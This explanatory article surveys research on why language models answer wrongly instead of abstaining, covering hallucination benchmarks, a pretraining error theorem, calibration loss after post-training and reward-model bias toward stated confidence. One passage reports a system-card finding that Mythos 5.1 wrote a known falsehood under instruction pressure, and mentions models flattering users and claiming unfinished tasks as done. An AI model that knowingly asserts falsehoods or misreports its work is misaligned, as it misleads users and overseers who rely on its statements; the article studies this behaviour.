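The gap between accuracy and restraint persisted in later models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis's last published results for the first version of the test. It got 67% right, but its net score of 43 implies it was wrong on 24%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got fewer questions right but scored higher, at 44.

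Net scores have nevertheless risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Most models scored lower on the new version, which makes Fable 5.2's score of 67 more impressive. Part of this progress comes from models knowing more, since a model doesn't need to guess when it knows the answer.

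### What a developer's own tests add

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, uses the public part of the same test. It grades each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

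Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43, compared with 57 on the other test. The gap could come from the tests' different questions or from Fable's safeguards, which pass some requests to a weaker model. A difference of a few points between two companies' published scores means little when scores for the same underlying model can differ by 14 points.

Models sometimes confidently state things they recognise as false. Anthropic also ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure, and Mythos 5.1 was less honest on it than other recent Claude models. When a developer's standing instructions pushed it to, it would write that the moon landing was faked, even though it recognised in its written reasoning that this was false. It justified this partly on the grounds that the request would do little harm. In Anthropic's broader audit, however, it flattered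 users less than earlier models did and less often claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't.

### Questions that have no answer

If a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can work out a dog's dose without knowing its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that, like a request for that dose, can't be answered as asked. Some lack a necessary detail, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have no known answer, concern events after the model's training, or don't make clear what the user wants.

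Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, counting any response that admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the flaw in the question. They used a language model to classify the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are an earlier generation than those in the AA-Omniscience results.

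Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. Allowing both models more reasoning before each answer raised accuracy, but abstention either did not improve or fell. The models often invented the missing detail and carried on.

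This comparison doesn't show that a correctness reward caused the change. Both reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written. Their training data contained few solutions that ended with "this can't be solved", so imitation alone could teach a model to always give an answer.

The models showed some recognition of the problem, since their chains of thought expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer, abstention rose in both kinds of model, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. At least some of the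 failure therefore comes from a habit of answering, which training can change, rather than an inability to recognise questions the models shouldn't answer.

### Errors that pretraining produces

A model can learn to make false statements before anyone has rated its answers. Kalai and colleagues support this with a proof that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Let $V$ be a set of true statements and $E$ a larger set of plausible false ones. Assume the training text, with distribution $p$, contains only true statements. A pretrained model $\hat p$ has error rate $\hat p(E)$, the total probability it assigns to false statements.

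Any such model can also serve as a judge of truth, which calls a statement true if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this judge on an equal mix of true statements drawn from the training distribution and false ones picked at random from $E$, and let $m$ be the share it misjudges. Then

$$\hat p(E)\;\ge\;2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between two totals, the probability that the model gives to all the statements it calls true and the probability that the training text gives them.

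The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Every false statement that the judge calls true has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so these statements' share of $E$ is at most the total probability the model gives them. The true statements that the judge calls false make up a share of the text that is at most $\delta$ more than the probability the model gives to everything below the threshold. That probability is split between the rest of $E$ and some true statements, and those true statements together have at most $|V|/|E|$. True and false statements each made up half of the test, so the two shares add up to $2m$, which gives $2m\le\hat p(E)+|V|/|E|+\delta$.

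Suppose, for example, that the text mentions everyone equally often, but the model couldn't learn the birthdays of 20% of people. The judge can only guess about those people, so it misjudges half of the statements about them, and $m$ is 10%. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the bound on the error rate is 20% minus 0.3% minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like these, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is an approximate lower limit on the error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

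Errors are avoidable under the theorem. A model that always said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but its $\delta$ would be close to 1, because hardly any of the training text consists of those words. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small by making the model imitate the text, and this imitation produces the errors. The proof leaves out the falsehoods in real text, which can only add to the errors.

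The theorem explains why a model names the wrong mountain, but not why it sounds sure. If a pretrained model names Mount Meru in 55 replies out of 100 and Mount Kenya in 40, the split shows a kind of doubt. But each user sees only one reply, which may contain no "perhaps", so the model can sound sure even if nobody rewarded confidence.

### What later training did to GPT-4

The best-known evidence that post-training (all training after pretraining) harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU and took the probability it assigned to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that answer. The model's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Its knowledge doesn't seem to have changed much, because its average score across the exams in the report only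 rose from 73.7% to 74.0%.

People often cite this result as proof that human feedback makes models overconfident. But it compares the model before and after all of its post-training, which also included imitating example answers. And part of the change would follow from maximising almost any reward, as a comparison of the two objectives shows. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer $y$ a probability $p(y)$ of being right, and the model gives that answer with probability $\pi(y)$. Pretraining in effect maximises the first of these sums, and a right-or-wrong reward maximises the second:

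$$\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_y p(y)\,\pi(y)$$

The first sum is largest when $\pi$ equals $p$, which is perfect calibration. The second is largest when the model always gives the most likely answer. If two possible answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a model that gives them at those rates is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, but its internal confidence is 100%, so its calibration error is 40 points instead of zero.

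A drift penalty keeps real training from going that far, but the pressure is the same whether the reward comes from an answer key or from raters who approve of right answers a little more often. The 2023 result therefore can't show that approval in particular was responsible. Training may also leave the underlying information intact. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that flattening their probabilities with a single adjustment fixed most of the problem.

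An error of 0.074 is also small compared with those for stated confidence, which is what a user sees.

### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) sorted answers from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The questions covered addition, anagrams, local geography, science and reformatting information. Newer and more heavily trained models got more questions right and avoided far fewer, but wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. When several of the fine-tuned models failed to answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer more than 60% of the time instead of avoiding the question. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

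This study counted any response that failed to address the question as avoidance, not only an honest "I don't know". An early model without fine-tuning may go off topic because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, so replacing that response with a wrong answer is less of a loss than it first appears. The models also differed in size, data and post-training at once, so the study documents a trend but can't attribute it to feedback.

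Since then, some developers' models have stopped following the trend. The share that passed 60% in 2024 measures nearly the same thing as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which was 86% for GPT-5.5 but only 4% for Gemini 4. The questions are different, so the 2024 and 2026 percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the leading companies all pretrain on similar text, so the spread among the 2026 models is hard to attribute to pretraining and more likely reflects what the companies chose to reward afterwards.

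### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined the reward model as a possible source of overconfidence. They took pairs of responses from a public dataset, one marked as better and one as worse, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of the responses. They chose the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, and explained the scale in a prompt.

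When two copies of the same response differed only in their stated confidence score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, whether the response was a better or a worse one. When the worse response had a high score and the better one had a low score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores. A model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model, showed the same bias.

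The reward models had learned from comparisons, so this is evidence about approval, though not direct evidence about people. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual training data rarely include stated confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the reward models much about them. The models may have extended a preference for assertive prose to the scores, or treated a 9 as better than a 2. In the comparisons that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched, raters mildly disliked expressions of doubt but didn't favour expressions of certainty.

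To see what the bias does in training, Leng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO, then asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. They checked the answers against known solutions on six tests. The table averages the results for answers the model gave without first writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
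| Before PPO | 0.43 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54% |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 54% |
| The same prompts, with a corrected reward model | 0.37 | 54% |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation | 0.33 | 54% |

The average calibration error fell slightly here after ordinary PPO, because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the error grew on five of the six tests, by at most two points. The damage is clearer in the third row. For that model, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked it to state its confidence, and the reward model scored the result. It was right 10.5% of the time on the school mathematics test, GSM8K, with a calibration error of 0.895. The two numbers add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed full confidence in every answer.

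One of the two corrections trains the reward model further on separate response pairs with random confidence scores attached, teaching it to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the reward model, so the nine-point drop in calibration error measures how much the bias mattered.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and removes the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, before scoring the response. If $\hat r$ is that score and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, the reward for training is

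$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the average score is 1. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states none. For a response that scores −1, the rewards are −3 and 1 respectively. Stating full confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response scores above average.

This rule isn't a proper scoring rule like the one in RLCR. The reward is linear in $s$, so a model whose expected score is even slightly above average maximizes its expected reward by reporting full confidence. Both corrections also use the reward model or its preference data, rather than an answer key, to determine which responses are good. Calibration on checked questions still improved, so preferences evidently carry some information about correctness. But an average error of 0.33 is still very large, and a reward model that scores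 a persuasive falsehood highly would still reward confidence in it.

### Correctness rewards and the scores companies compete on

Rewards for correctness, as well as for human approval, may make models confidently wrong. AbstentionBench separates the two by comparing versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from preferences through DPO, and finally trained with PPO, with a reward when a program verified that it had answered correctly or followed instructions.

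Abstention mostly rose during the first two stages and fell in the third. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply when the model began imitating example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest those examples contained too few questions of this kind. They found consistent results in the 70-billion-parameter version.

In this model, training on approval made abstention more common and training on correctness made it less common, the opposite of what critics of people-pleasing chatbots would expect. However, this result comes from a single family of models, and the preference data came from curated comparisons, not from users who had asked something they didn't know. Training on preferences can teach a model to abstain if whoever compares the answers recognises that the question is flawed.

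The fall in the last stage agrees with experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which a right-or-wrong reward made models abstain less often. Wei and colleagues greatly reduced errors by scoring a wrong answer below an abstention, so the remedy doesn't require giving up correctness rewards.

Benchmarks can affect models less directly, if companies adjust training to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks favour guessing, but some of the incentives have since changed. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index by which Artificial Analysis ranks models, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. If $a$ is the share of right answers and $h$ the hallucination rate, the test contributes

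$$0.10\,a+0.05\,(1-h)$$

If a model gets 50% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and declines 30%, its hallucination rate $h$ is 0.4. Turning a few abstentions into guesses would raise accuracy $a$ and usually $h$ too. The contribution grows only if the guesses have more than about a 62% chance of being right, whereas an ordinary accuracy score has no such minimum.

The formula can also penalise a model for getting more answers right. Fable 5.2 gets roughly 79% of questions right, 12% wrong and 9% neither, for a contribution of 0.1004. If it turned one point of abstentions into right answers, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its 12 points of errors would be out of a remaining 20 rather than 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The contribution would fall to 0.1000. A simple penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

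It isn't publicly known whether any company has changed how it trains its models because of such scores. Errors fell in the year after AA-Omniscience appeared, but models' factual knowledge also improved, and developers changed their training in many other ways.

### Which comparisons isolate a cause

| Comparison | What differed | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before and after post-training | Everything after pretraining | Post-training as a whole harmed calibration |
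| Older and newer models in the Nature study | Size, data and post-training | A trend, with no particular cause |
| Reasoning models and the models they came from | Imitation of written reasoning | Learning to reason in this way reduced abstention |
| Tülu 3, stage by stage | One stage of training at a time | The stage with correctness rewards reduced abstention |
| Leng and colleagues, third and fourth rows | The reward model | A biased approval reward inflated stated confidence |
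| Wei and colleagues, two rewards | The value of a wrong answer | Right-or-wrong scoring caused many of the errors |

Only the last two change the reward and nothing else, and both used models with about 8 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 comparison comes close, but its training stages differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so a correctness stage that included unanswerable questions might have had a different effect. The case for blaming pretraining rests mainly on a theorem, along with the observation that pretrained models make false statements before they receive any feedback.

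The causes also combine, so none of them has a fixed share of the blame. On AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 doesn't answer about 21 of every 100 questions correctly, presumably mostly because it never learned the answers or can't recall them. Later training couldn't supply most of those facts, but it could influence how many of the 21 questions the model declined. The model declined or partly answered nine and got 12 wrong. A pretrained model would probably have attempted nearly all 21, so some of the 12 wrong answers may be errors that feedback failed to remove rather than errors it created.

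The effect of thumbs votes is the hardest part to assess, because neither Meta nor OpenAI reported how often its model was wrong or abstained before and after training on users' reactions. Either company could measure their effect by running a test such as AA-Omniscience on two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward included votes.
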